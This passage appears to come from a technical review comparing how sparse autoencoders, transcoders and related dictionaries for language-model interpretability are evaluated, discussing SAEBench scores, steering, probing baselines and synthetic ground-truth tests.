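On Pythia-160M, the frontier is similar to the one on Gemma, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears. This fits the earlier point that small models may represent labelled concepts too weakly for such tests.

The two set-ups differ in other ways that could contribute. Pythia-160M has 768 neurons per activation and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so a 65,000-latent dictionary has 85 latents per neuron on Pythia and 28 on Gemma. The highest target L0, 640, is also close to Pythia's 768 neurons, and Gao and colleagues saw their trends fail in that range. Scaling both dictionary width and L0 with activation length might give a fairer test of the effect of model size.

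Scores also depend on the layer. In Gemma Scope, unlearning scores were near zero at the last layer tested in each model, regardless of width, and probing scores rose towards later layers. In the December 2024 results, wider dictionaries were always worse at probing in layer 5 of Gemma, but results were mixed at later layers. The main comparison of the seven types uses one layer of one model, so it can't show whether the types would rank the same at layer 5.

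### Newer types of SAE

Later papers have proposed new types of dictionary and evaluated them on some of the SAEBench measures. Several fit the pattern that a good position on the frontier of reconstruction against sparsity does little to predict other scores. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from existing dictionaries, continues their training in a new form at nearly the same L0, and reports better reconstruction. It doesn't claim that the result is more interpretable, but it checks that a probe using all the latents does no worse than before on eight classification tasks. This check is weak because such a probe can succeed even if each concept is scattered over thousands of latents. The matching pursuit SAEs in SynthSAEBench are a clearer example, because they have the best reconstruction but recover the true features poorly.

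*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds random masking to SAE training and finds gains in probing, SCR and TPP. More masking reduced absorption further, but the dictionaries then explained less of the variance, so judging by the frontier alone would favor less masking.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, report that one type of SAE did well on reconstruction, SCR and TPP. It varies the number of active latents with the difficulty of the text. They had a language model rate the complexity of 250,000 texts from 0 to 10, trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activations, and used the prediction to set the number of active latents between 20 and 320. At equal sparsity, the SAE had lower reconstruction error than seven other types. It also had much higher SCR scores and beat most types on TPP, where Matryoshka did well too.

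This would be good evidence that the frontier can predict other scores, but the dictionaries had very little training. Yao and colleagues trained them on one activation from each text, or 250,000 activations, compared with 500 million in SAEBench. At 2,048 activations per training step, that is about 122 steps instead of about 244,000. Karvonen and colleagues saved copies of some of their dictionaries during training and found that many scores reached most of their final value by about 50 million tokens, 200 times as many as Yao and colleagues used. The other types had the same short training, so the comparison was fair, but it may mostly show which type learns fastest. Yao and colleagues also ran the SCR test on Pythia-160M, where SAEBench found that SCR ranks the types differently than on Gemma.

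Yao and colleagues find less absorption in their dictionary than in SAEBench's fully trained ones, and they take this as a sign of how efficient their method is. But absorption grows during training, so a dictionary that has barely started training would be expected to have less.

Some releases still use few scores beyond reconstruction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a large set of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Qwen3 language models and evaluated them by variance explained, effect on the model's predictions, and one steering test that tried to make the model refuse requests. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original, so even the two measures of fidelity disagreed about L0.

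The best L0 can also differ between two versions of the same kind of test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested dictionaries with 16,000 latents at L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320. On sae-probes, which the maintainers added to SAEBench after publication, 320 gave the best result in every setting. On SAEBench's own version, 320 was among the best values but not always the best. An L0 of 320 is more than twice the upper end of the range Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

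These later results are hard to combine because each paper uses its own set of scores. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses five: loss recovered, variance explained, one-latent probing, SCR and TPP. It describes them as robust for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the Pythia results, where probing, SCR and TPP were among the scores that changed most. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports probing on 113 tasks and RAVEL for its SAEs on Gemma.

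Papers may omit some scores for convenience. According to SAEBench's package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, automated explanation requires a key for OpenAI's paid service, and unlearning requires permission to use the hazardous-biology data. Whatever the reason, an omitted score might have ranked the paper's new type of dictionary lower. Readers can't tell from the selected scores alone whether the frontier agrees with the other measures.

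### How few concepts the scores cover

Six of the eight scores need labelled concepts, and the labels cover very little of what a language model represents.

| Score | Labelled material |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets |
| Absorption | 26 first letters |
| SCR | Four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories |
| TPP | Five professions and five product categories |
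| RAVEL | Three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates |
| Unlearning | Hazardous biology |

One-latent probing uses at most 35 latents from a dictionary of 65,000, or about 0.05%. TPP deletes 20 latents for each of ten classes, so it tests at most 200. Two dictionaries could differ greatly in the remaining 99% of their latents and still get the same scores on both measures. Automated explanation covers more of the dictionary because it samples 1,000 latents at random, but in earlier work it often failed to distinguish between types of dictionary.

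Some of the measures also share labels. SCR and TPP use the same two datasets, short biographies and Amazon reviews, and probing also uses both. If Matryoshka is especially good at representing professions and product categories, that would raise all three scores. Its leads on SCR, TPP and probing are therefore weaker evidence than three leads on unrelated concepts would be. Absorption and RAVEL use different material, so Matryoshka's lead on those two is more informative.

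Karvonen and colleagues considered several question sets for testing whether knowledge had been removed. Before unlearning, Gemma 2 2B answered only one of them well enough for its removal to be measured, so the unlearning measure covers just one topic.

Probing has the most tasks but separates the dictionaries least. Scores fall in a narrow range across types, widths and L0 values, and Gao and colleagues had found their 61-task version "quite noisy". Every dictionary clearly beat a probe on the model's own neurons, which scored 0.65, so the scores do show that training an SAE achieves something. The advantage over principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which activations vary most, grew as the number of latents rose from one to five. Chanin likewise found sae-probes the most reliable of the scores he tested but still poor at separating variants of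 the same type.

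## Interpretability scores compared with performance in use

SAEBench has no steering test, although steering is one of the main uses researchers propose for dictionaries. Many of these researchers assume that if people can describe the concept a latent represents, they can use the latent to steer the model's writing towards that concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the dictionaries with the best explanation scores also steer best.

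### Ninety dictionaries, explained and then steered

The comparison uses 90 SAEs, 30 trained on each of three open language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Each set of 30 combines five SAE types (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) with six L0 targets from about 50 to about 820. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens, so neither width nor training length can explain the differences between them.

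For the explanation score, Wang and colleagues followed SAEBench and averaged over 100 latents per dictionary. For the steering score, they applied AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), to the same 100 latents. They added a multiple of a latent's direction while the model replied to ten everyday instructions, and a language model judged the replies. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly the latent's concept appeared ($C$), how well the reply matched the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

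$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent, relevant reply without the concept scores 0. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths on five of the instructions and used the best one for the other five, which gave the final score.

Steering mostly failed, with average scores from 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Any nonzero score is at least 1, so more than four in five replies must have scored zero.

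Across all 90 dictionaries, Kendall's tau between the explanation and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the scores put two randomly chosen dictionaries in the same order about 65% of the time. The explanation score therefore gives some information about steering, but anyone using it to choose between two dictionaries would pick the one that steers worse about a third of the time.

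### Comparing like with like

Explanation scores tend to fall as L0 rises, so if steering scores fall too, some of the agreement between them may come from L0 alone. To control for this, Wang and colleagues aimed to vary one part of the design at a time. They grouped the dictionaries by type, L0 target or model, computed tau within each group, and averaged the results for each grouping. The average was 0.26 by type, 0.17 by L0 target and 0.33 by model, and the mean of the three is 0.25.

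| L0 target | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

By type, tau was 0.42 for JumpReLU, 0.39 for TopK, 0.36 for ReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and −0.20 for Gated.

The data support agreement between explanation scores and steering at low L0 much better than they support a reversal at high L0 or for Gated SAEs. Each L0 group has only 15 dictionaries, and randomly shuffling the scores would give a tau between about −0.37 and 0.37. The low-L0 tau of 0.54 is well outside that range, while the high-L0 tau of −0.22 is well inside it. The Gated result is also within the range expected by chance for its 18 dictionaries.

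The group sizes also show that the method does not quite match its description. Each group fixes the model, the dictionary type or the L0 and lets the other two vary. An L0 group has 15 members because it pools five types from three models, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare dictionaries for different models. In practice, researchers usually have one model and a rough L0 in mind, but only 180 of the 4,005 pairs match on both, and Wang and colleagues give no separate tau for them.

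Their figures allow a rougher check. Tau is 0.17 for pairs with the same L0 target (58% in the same order), which implies about 0.32 (66%) for pairs with different targets. Tau is 0.33 for pairs from the same model and about 0.28 for pairs from different models. So pooling the models did not create the association, but L0 seems to account for part of it. For someone who has already chosen an L0, the explanation score is less useful than the overall figure suggests.

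Tau may also be inflated because the steering and explanation scores both depend on the latent's written description. The steering judge checks the steered text for the concept named in that description, so if the description is wrong, both scores fall, whatever the latent's direction does to the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports such a latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. It picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. A steering judge looking for researchers would have found text about Italy and given the latent zero. Noise has the opposite effect, since steering averages made up mostly of zeros are imprecise, and imprecision pulls tau towards zero. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

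### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Most latents steer badly, so Wang and colleagues looked for a cheap way to find the good ones. They gave the model a neutral opening, "From my experience,", turned one latent up tenfold, and measured how the probability of the likeliest next token changed:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

If the highest token probability is 0.5 normally and 0.1 after the change, $\Delta C$ is 1.6. A negative value means the latent made the model more confident. They ranked latents by the size of $\Delta C$ in either direction, tested several subsets from the extremes and kept the subset that steered best for each dictionary. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B.

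When they compared explanation scores with steering again, the association disappeared (tau = −0.07, interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best.

That conclusion goes further than the calculation. The second tau compares the explanation score with each dictionary's *percentage gain* from selection, while the first compared it with the steering score itself. These can behave quite differently, as four invented dictionaries show:

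| Dictionary | Explanation score | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 110% |
| B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.276 | 130% |
| C | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.280 | 100% |
| D | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.352 | 120% |

The explanation score ranks the dictionaries in the same order as their steering performance, both before and after selection, but its tau with the gain from selection is 0. Easily explained dictionaries therefore do not tend to benefit more from selection. The tau with the gain does not measure whether they still steer better afterwards, which they do here.

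Selecting latents by their effect on the output could also remove a real link between explanation scores and steering scores. Suppose steering depends mainly on the share of a dictionary's latents that affect the output at all, and dictionaries that are easier to explain have a larger share. Keeping only latents with a strong effect brings every dictionary's share close to 100%, which removes the variation that connected the two scores. The explanation score would then be informative about the dictionary as a whole, and useless only to people who can first test every latent's effect.

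The selected subsets can also be as small as one latent from each end of the ranking, and keeping the best of several subsets favors lucky results, so the gains are noisier. Wang and colleagues don't report tau between the selected latents' explanation scores and their own steering scores, or a control using random subsets of the same size. Together, these would show whether the two scores still correlate after selection.

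Selecting latents changed some rankings. Gemma 2 2B dictionaries were slightly worse for steering than Gemma 2 9B dictionaries before selection and better after it. BatchTopK and Gated SAEs generally gained the most, and TopK gave mixed results. So the best SAE type for steering may depend on whether users screen latents first.

### Probing against simple baselines

Probing is a practical use when the goal is to detect something, such as a harmful request. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs would help someone who already has ordinary classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from spotting a front-page headline to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ran them on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They then repeated the process with probes built on SAE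 latents added to the candidates.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result fell slightly. The overall result was similar with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the text changed, for example through translation, SAE probes usually lost more accuracy than plain logistic regression.

The probing results also rank the dictionaries. Those with larger L0 did better, and width hardly mattered. The comparison of dictionary types covered eight from the SAEBench collection on Gemma 2 2B, averaging each dictionary's result over all tasks and keeping the best L0 for each type. Newer types, which improved the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, did only slightly better at probing. The trend was not statistically significant, and the spread within the data was much larger than the improvement.

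Changing the test labels can reorder the methods too. One of the 113 tasks uses a standard dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of them and disagreed with the official label on 25%. Against the corrected labels, a single SAE latent, a probe using 128 latents and logistic regression were about equally accurate. On only the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, with logistic regression well behind. One likely reason is that a classifier with many adjustable weights can learn the mistakes in its training labels more easily than a single latent with almost nothing to adjust.

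Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) found a similar gap in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests and tested them on kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) left out of training. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. Probes on a few SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

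In the same project, the team continued training its dictionaries on chat conversations and, in some versions, replaced some latents with new ones. Probing improved, but explanation scores could fall below those of the earlier dictionaries when latents were replaced. Smith and colleagues think the new latents were less well trained than the ones they replaced, and that the old latents had kept the explanation score up without being useful for this task.

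They also found that the explanation score depends on how it is averaged over latents. For example, a dictionary might have 15,000 latents that are easy to explain, each active on one token in 100,000, and 1,000 that nobody can explain, each active on half of all tokens. By the plain average, 94% of the latents are explainable. But on a typical token, about 500 unexplainable latents are active and almost no explainable ones, so weighting each latent by how often it is active gives a score near zero. In the team's comparison, the plain average showed no clear pattern across dictionary types. The weighted average fell as L0 rose for nearly all types, except for JumpReLU dictionaries trained with an extra penalty on very active latents, which became easier to explain again at high L0. The weighted average matches what someone finds when reading the active latents on a piece of text.

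### Does the dictionary that probes best also steer best?

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether the dictionaries that do best at sparse probing also steer best. Wang and colleagues had the data, because they ran sparse probing on the same 90 dictionaries they steered with, but they compared only the explanation score with steering. They note that Qwen's dictionaries were a little behind the best Gemma ones at probing. Qwen's dictionaries steered best, both before and after selection, so probing and steering favour different dictionaries here. This is weak evidence because the language models also differ.

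The best L0 may also differ between probing and steering. On Gemma 2 9B, probing worked best at the largest L0. Steering probably works best at a lower one, because explanation scores fall as L0 rises and agree with steering scores more often when L0 varies. This evidence is indirect, and a plot of steering scores against L0 would settle the question.

A more basic reason to expect detection and steering to produce different rankings is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction the model uses to represent it. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and an unrelated signal adds the same random amount to both coordinates. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the random signal and leaves only the concept. Its direction is (1, −1). But the model represents the concept as (1, 0), so steering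 along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

One commenter on the DeepMind post reported that, in experiments in 2023, the directions found by linear probes classified very well but were useless for steering. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other gave a direction that worked for both classification and steering. Principal component analysis was worse for classification but still quite good for steering. A single SAE latent can have the same mismatch, because the encoder is used for detection and the decoder for steering. Chanin's shuffled dictionary, which did almost as well as the intact one in probing, would have steered towards the wrong concepts.

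A latent can also detect a concept well by responding to something correlated with it. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, one latent that responds mainly to punctuation such as full stops separated human from machine-written text fairly well, because the machine-written samples ended in a full stop more often. Steering with this latent would presumably change the punctuation but not the style.

SAEs as a group do badly against simple baselines in both probing and steering. Wu and colleagues subtitled their AxBench paper "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and Smith and colleagues cite it as a negative result for steering alongside the ones for probing. These results rank SAEs below other methods for both uses, but they don't show which SAE is best for either.

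### Telling the senses of a word apart

Another test measures whether a dictionary separates the meanings of a word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and a gap between teeth. For each sentence, they found the latent most active on the word. A good dictionary should give the same latent when the meanings match and different latents when they don't.

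Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and ranked the types by F1, counting a pair as positive when the meanings match. ReLU scored 0.76, JumpReLU at most 0.67, depending on the settings, and TopK at most 0.66. TopK and JumpReLU exist largely because they improve the frontier, so they conclude that improving the frontier does not necessarily produce latents with cleaner meanings.

The best JumpReLU dictionary scored slightly higher than the best TopK dictionary on F1, but this order is an artefact of the metric. A dictionary whose most active latent never changed would call every pair a match, giving 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67. The best JumpReLU dictionary did almost exactly this, with 99.5% recall and 50% precision. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The best TopK dictionary had an F1 of 0.66, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 67%,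 which is clearly better than JumpReLU's.

Even ReLU's lead is uncertain. Its F1 and recall imply an accuracy of 72%, but another table in the same paper gives 66% for what appears to be the same set-up. The lower figure would put ReLU level with TopK.

The comparison is also unfair to the frontier because it did not hold sparsity equal. ReLU had an L0 of 531, the JumpReLU dictionaries had 729 to 831, and the TopK dictionaries kept 96, 192 or 384 latents. GPT-2 Small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries are hardly sparse. A public Gemma 2 2B dictionary, trained with far more care, got 52% accuracy. Either that dictionary does not distinguish word meanings, or the most active latent on a word often represents something other than its meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility as a limitation. The test shows that accuracy stops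 improving with width at around 64 times the activation length in one layer, but in another layer it was still rising at 128 times.

### Finding concepts or acting on them

Several researchers replied that probing is the wrong test of a dictionary. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about their paper, that the best current case for SAEs is in interpretive work such as finding flaws in a dataset. A commenter argued that even an ideal SAE, with every concept in its own latent and no reconstruction error, could do worse than ordinary probes in their set-up. Another commenter accepted that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown concepts, but called them a setback for the hope that SAEs would be more broadly useful.

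Marks, replying to the DeepMind post, agrees that a perfect dictionary might not beat dense probes. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in place of people. For three tasks where the test text differed from the training text, they had the model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions and kept only the top ones. Keeping one latent instead of eight raised the scores on two tasks by 0.02 and 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third task seems to have needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in text.

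One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the English phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On French sentences its score dropped to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for the English text it was based on, but readers could not tell from it that the latent would miss the same concept in another language.

Marks also disagrees that most of the value lies in discovery, and attributes only about 35% of it to that use. He sees more value in controlling what a model relies on when no labelled data isolate the problem, such as removing gender from a profession classifier without gender labels. That would favour dictionaries whose latents people can both recognise and delete cleanly, so a high explanation score would matter but could not decide the ranking alone.

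No published ranking compares dictionaries by how much they help people discover things. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark that gives researchers a short time to solve interpretive problems. They say SAEs might beat other methods on it because sites such as Neuronpedia already publish descriptions of SAE latents. This benchmark would partly reward public documentation, so a well-documented dictionary could beat a better one that nobody had described.

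## Transcoders, crosscoders and sparse autoencoders compared

Every dictionary ranked so far encodes an activation and reconstructs that same activation. Transcoders and crosscoders use the same kind of sparse latents but have different targets, so a lower error for one method than another means little unless both errors measure the same quantity.

### What each method reconstructs

A layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The MLP passes its input $x$ through several thousand hidden units called MLP neurons and adds its output $y$ to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer.

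An SAE for the MLP output encodes $y$ and rebuilds $y$. A transcoder encodes $x$ and predicts $y$. If $f$ gives the latents' values, the two errors are

$$\text{SAE: } \lVert y - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(y) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } \lVert y - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) \rVert^2$$

A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, which lets researchers follow a computation from one layer's latents to the next layer's.

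| Method | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output at the same layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs at every layer | MLP outputs at the same layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | All of those activations |

Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and the MLP output has a variance of 4. An SAE that misses 10% of the residual stream's variance leaves an error of 10, while a transcoder that misses 50% of the MLP output's variance leaves an error of 2. The SAE misses a five times smaller share of the variance, but it adds five times as much error to the model's activations.

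Even when an SAE and a transcoder share the target $y$, their errors measure different things. The SAE receives $y$ as input, so its error comes only from compression, while the transcoder must also compute $y$ from $x$. A fairer common measure is the added loss, the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real MLP output, but it works only if both methods replace the same part of the model.

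### Explanation scores and added loss

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained TopK dictionaries of each kind on the MLPs of Pythia-160M, all with $y$ as the target. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x + b$$

On three larger models, the comparison covered only SAEs and skip transcoders. A language model described about 500 latents per dictionary, and a judge then used the descriptions in three tests. In detection, the judge decided whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decided whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Detection and fuzzing used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score 50%. In simulation, which covered only 50 latents per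 dictionary, the judge predicted how strongly the latent is active on each token.

| Model and L0 | Method | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Added loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
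| | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder beats the SAE on every explanation score but has worse added loss. The skip transcoder beats the SAE on all four metrics, and the same holds on Pythia-410M.

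The linear skip connection helps because, with 32 latents active, a transcoder's output can vary with its input along at most 32 directions, while an MLP's response usually varies along many more. If part of what the MLP does is rescale its whole input, a plain transcoder has to use latents for that, but the skip connection can do it without any.

This repair has a drawback that none of the four scores measures. The skip matrix does part of the computation, but no latent describes that part, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work. SAEs can't use the same repair, because an SAE with a skip connection could copy its input and reach zero error without using any latents.

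Some of the numbers look unreliable. The plain transcoder added more loss with 64 active latents than with 32, although extra latents should reduce it, so at least one of the two probably trained badly. On Gemma, the SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance at four layers, while a public Gemma SAE trained on the MLP output of a layer in the same range explains about 70%. The large gap in added loss on Gemma may therefore reflect a weak SAE.

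The skip transcoder does less well against the SAE in tests with labelled concepts. In sparse probing, it beat the SAE at five of six Pythia-160M layers but lost at layers 10, 14 and 18 of Gemma. On Llama, the SAE had less feature absorption at six of eight layers, although the paper calls the absorption results noisy.

### Two public dictionaries for the same Gemma layer

*Gemma Scope* (2024) had already found that Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B added more loss than its SAEs on MLP outputs at equal L0. Its researchers suggested that transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to Gemma's type of MLP, or that JumpReLU and other training details may help SAEs more than transcoders. These transcoders had no skip connection, so the finding is consistent with the results for plain transcoders on Pythia.

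In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated the public dictionaries for layer 13 on SAEBench.

| Score | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Automated explanation | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 |
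| RAVEL, cause | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| SCR | 0.170 | 0.104 |

The SAE leads on three scores and the transcoder on four, but only the difference in variance explained is large compared with the reported uncertainty. The SAE's lead on isolation is also misleading because its cause score is almost zero. The edits hardly ever changed the intended attribute, and an edit that has no effect also leaves the other attributes unchanged.

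The transcoder's advantage in explanation was about 11 points in fuzzing on Pythia but is less than 1 point here. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two studies used different models, dictionaries and scoring procedures.

Human counts of interpretable latents come from small samples and partly contradict each other. One of the paper's authors read the top ten texts for 50 latents from each dictionary and judged 27 of the transcoder's latents interpretable, compared with 15 of the SAE's. Most of the gap came from latents for surface patterns, such as a particular word (16 versus 6). Latents for broader concepts were about equally common (11 versus 9).

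Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared a transcoder with an SAE trained on MLP inputs. They judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 for the SAE. The SAE had more latents that responded to a single token regardless of context, 16 against the transcoder's 6. The studies therefore differ on which method produces shallower latents.

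### A language model with known neurons

None of these comparisons can show which method finds the units that the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, in which those units are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute on any token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly the sum of 8 known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value.

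One experiment compared an SAE and a transcoder trained on a model's middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The similarity score is the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest latent direction, averaged over neurons. The transcoder had a normalised error of 0.010 and a similarity of 0.709, while the SAE had 0.038 and 0.465. For scale, 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would give a similarity of about 0.24.

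The SAE failed even though the data fit its assumptions perfectly. A dictionary of the true vectors would have been a valid solution, and the SAE had the right width and L0. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Many sets of directions can rebuild the outputs fairly well, but fewer can also predict them from the MLP's inputs.

They repeated the comparison at other sparsity levels and with other dictionary types, using three training runs for each.

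| Type and L0 | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder scores best in every row on both measures. Error and similarity rank the ten dictionaries in nearly the same order, with only 3 of 45 pairs reversed (Kendall's tau of 0.87). In SynthSAEBench, by contrast, the ranking by reconstruction was almost the reverse of the ranking by recovery. Matryoshka recovered features best in that benchmark but ranks worst in this test. One possible reason is that SynthSAEBench has designed hierarchies and too few latents to cover them, whereas this test has one latent per neuron and no designed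 hierarchy.

The test also favours transcoders because this MLP is itself a transcoder. It multiplies the input by a matrix, keeps the largest values and adds up output vectors. The checks with other L0 values and with BatchTopK remove the exact match, but most of the resemblance remains. A harder test would use a dense copy of the same MLP. Korznikov and colleagues trained one with 1,024 neurons, each of which mixes about 150 of the original ones. The original neurons are known, so the test would need no assumptions about superposition in the copy.

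Recovering the neurons matters only if they are also good units. Part of the evidence that they are is an automated-explanation score. A judge classified 20 texts for each of 100 neurons with an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.667 for one with the same number of neurons. These gaps are large, but barely trained dictionaries can also score well on explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found a recognisable meaning in each. In 15 of 16 prompts, they found that at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the probability of the model's predicted word.

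### When reconstruction and replacement disagree

Ordinary MLP neurons can serve as a baseline for transcoders too. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons on each token, about as many as a transcoder has active latents. They counted a neuron's positive and negative values as separate units.

On Gemma 3 4B, this pruned MLP was at first worse than predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct it. The corrected MLP changed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but its reconstruction error was still much higher. The two metrics therefore rank neurons and transcoders in opposite orders.

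The comparison is slightly uneven because the linear map was fitted to reduce both reconstruction error and KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only to reduce reconstruction error. Training the transcoders on both might change the ranking.

Other scores also disagree. On 113 probing tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoders in all eight comparisons. Judges could tell apart the strongest activations of neurons about as well as those of transcoder latents, but they did worse with neurons when the examples covered the full range of activation strengths.

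The transcoder scored higher than neurons when probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, although neurons still averaged 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Judging by the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder's latent responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Chanin's earlier synthetic tests showed that probing scores can be high without a dedicated latent.

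They also found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of 13 public transcoders, such copies make up around half of all latent activity. This tendency may partly explain the Sparse Transformer result, since a method that often relearns neurons will do well when neurons are the right answer, even if they are not the right units in an ordinary model.

### Weighting explanations by how often latents are active

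Paulo and colleagues counted every latent equally. The frequency-weighted average that Smith and colleagues used is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the explanation score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, show that this choice can change which method wins. They tested dictionaries whose latents can only be 0 or 1, so that no information hides in how strongly a latent is active.

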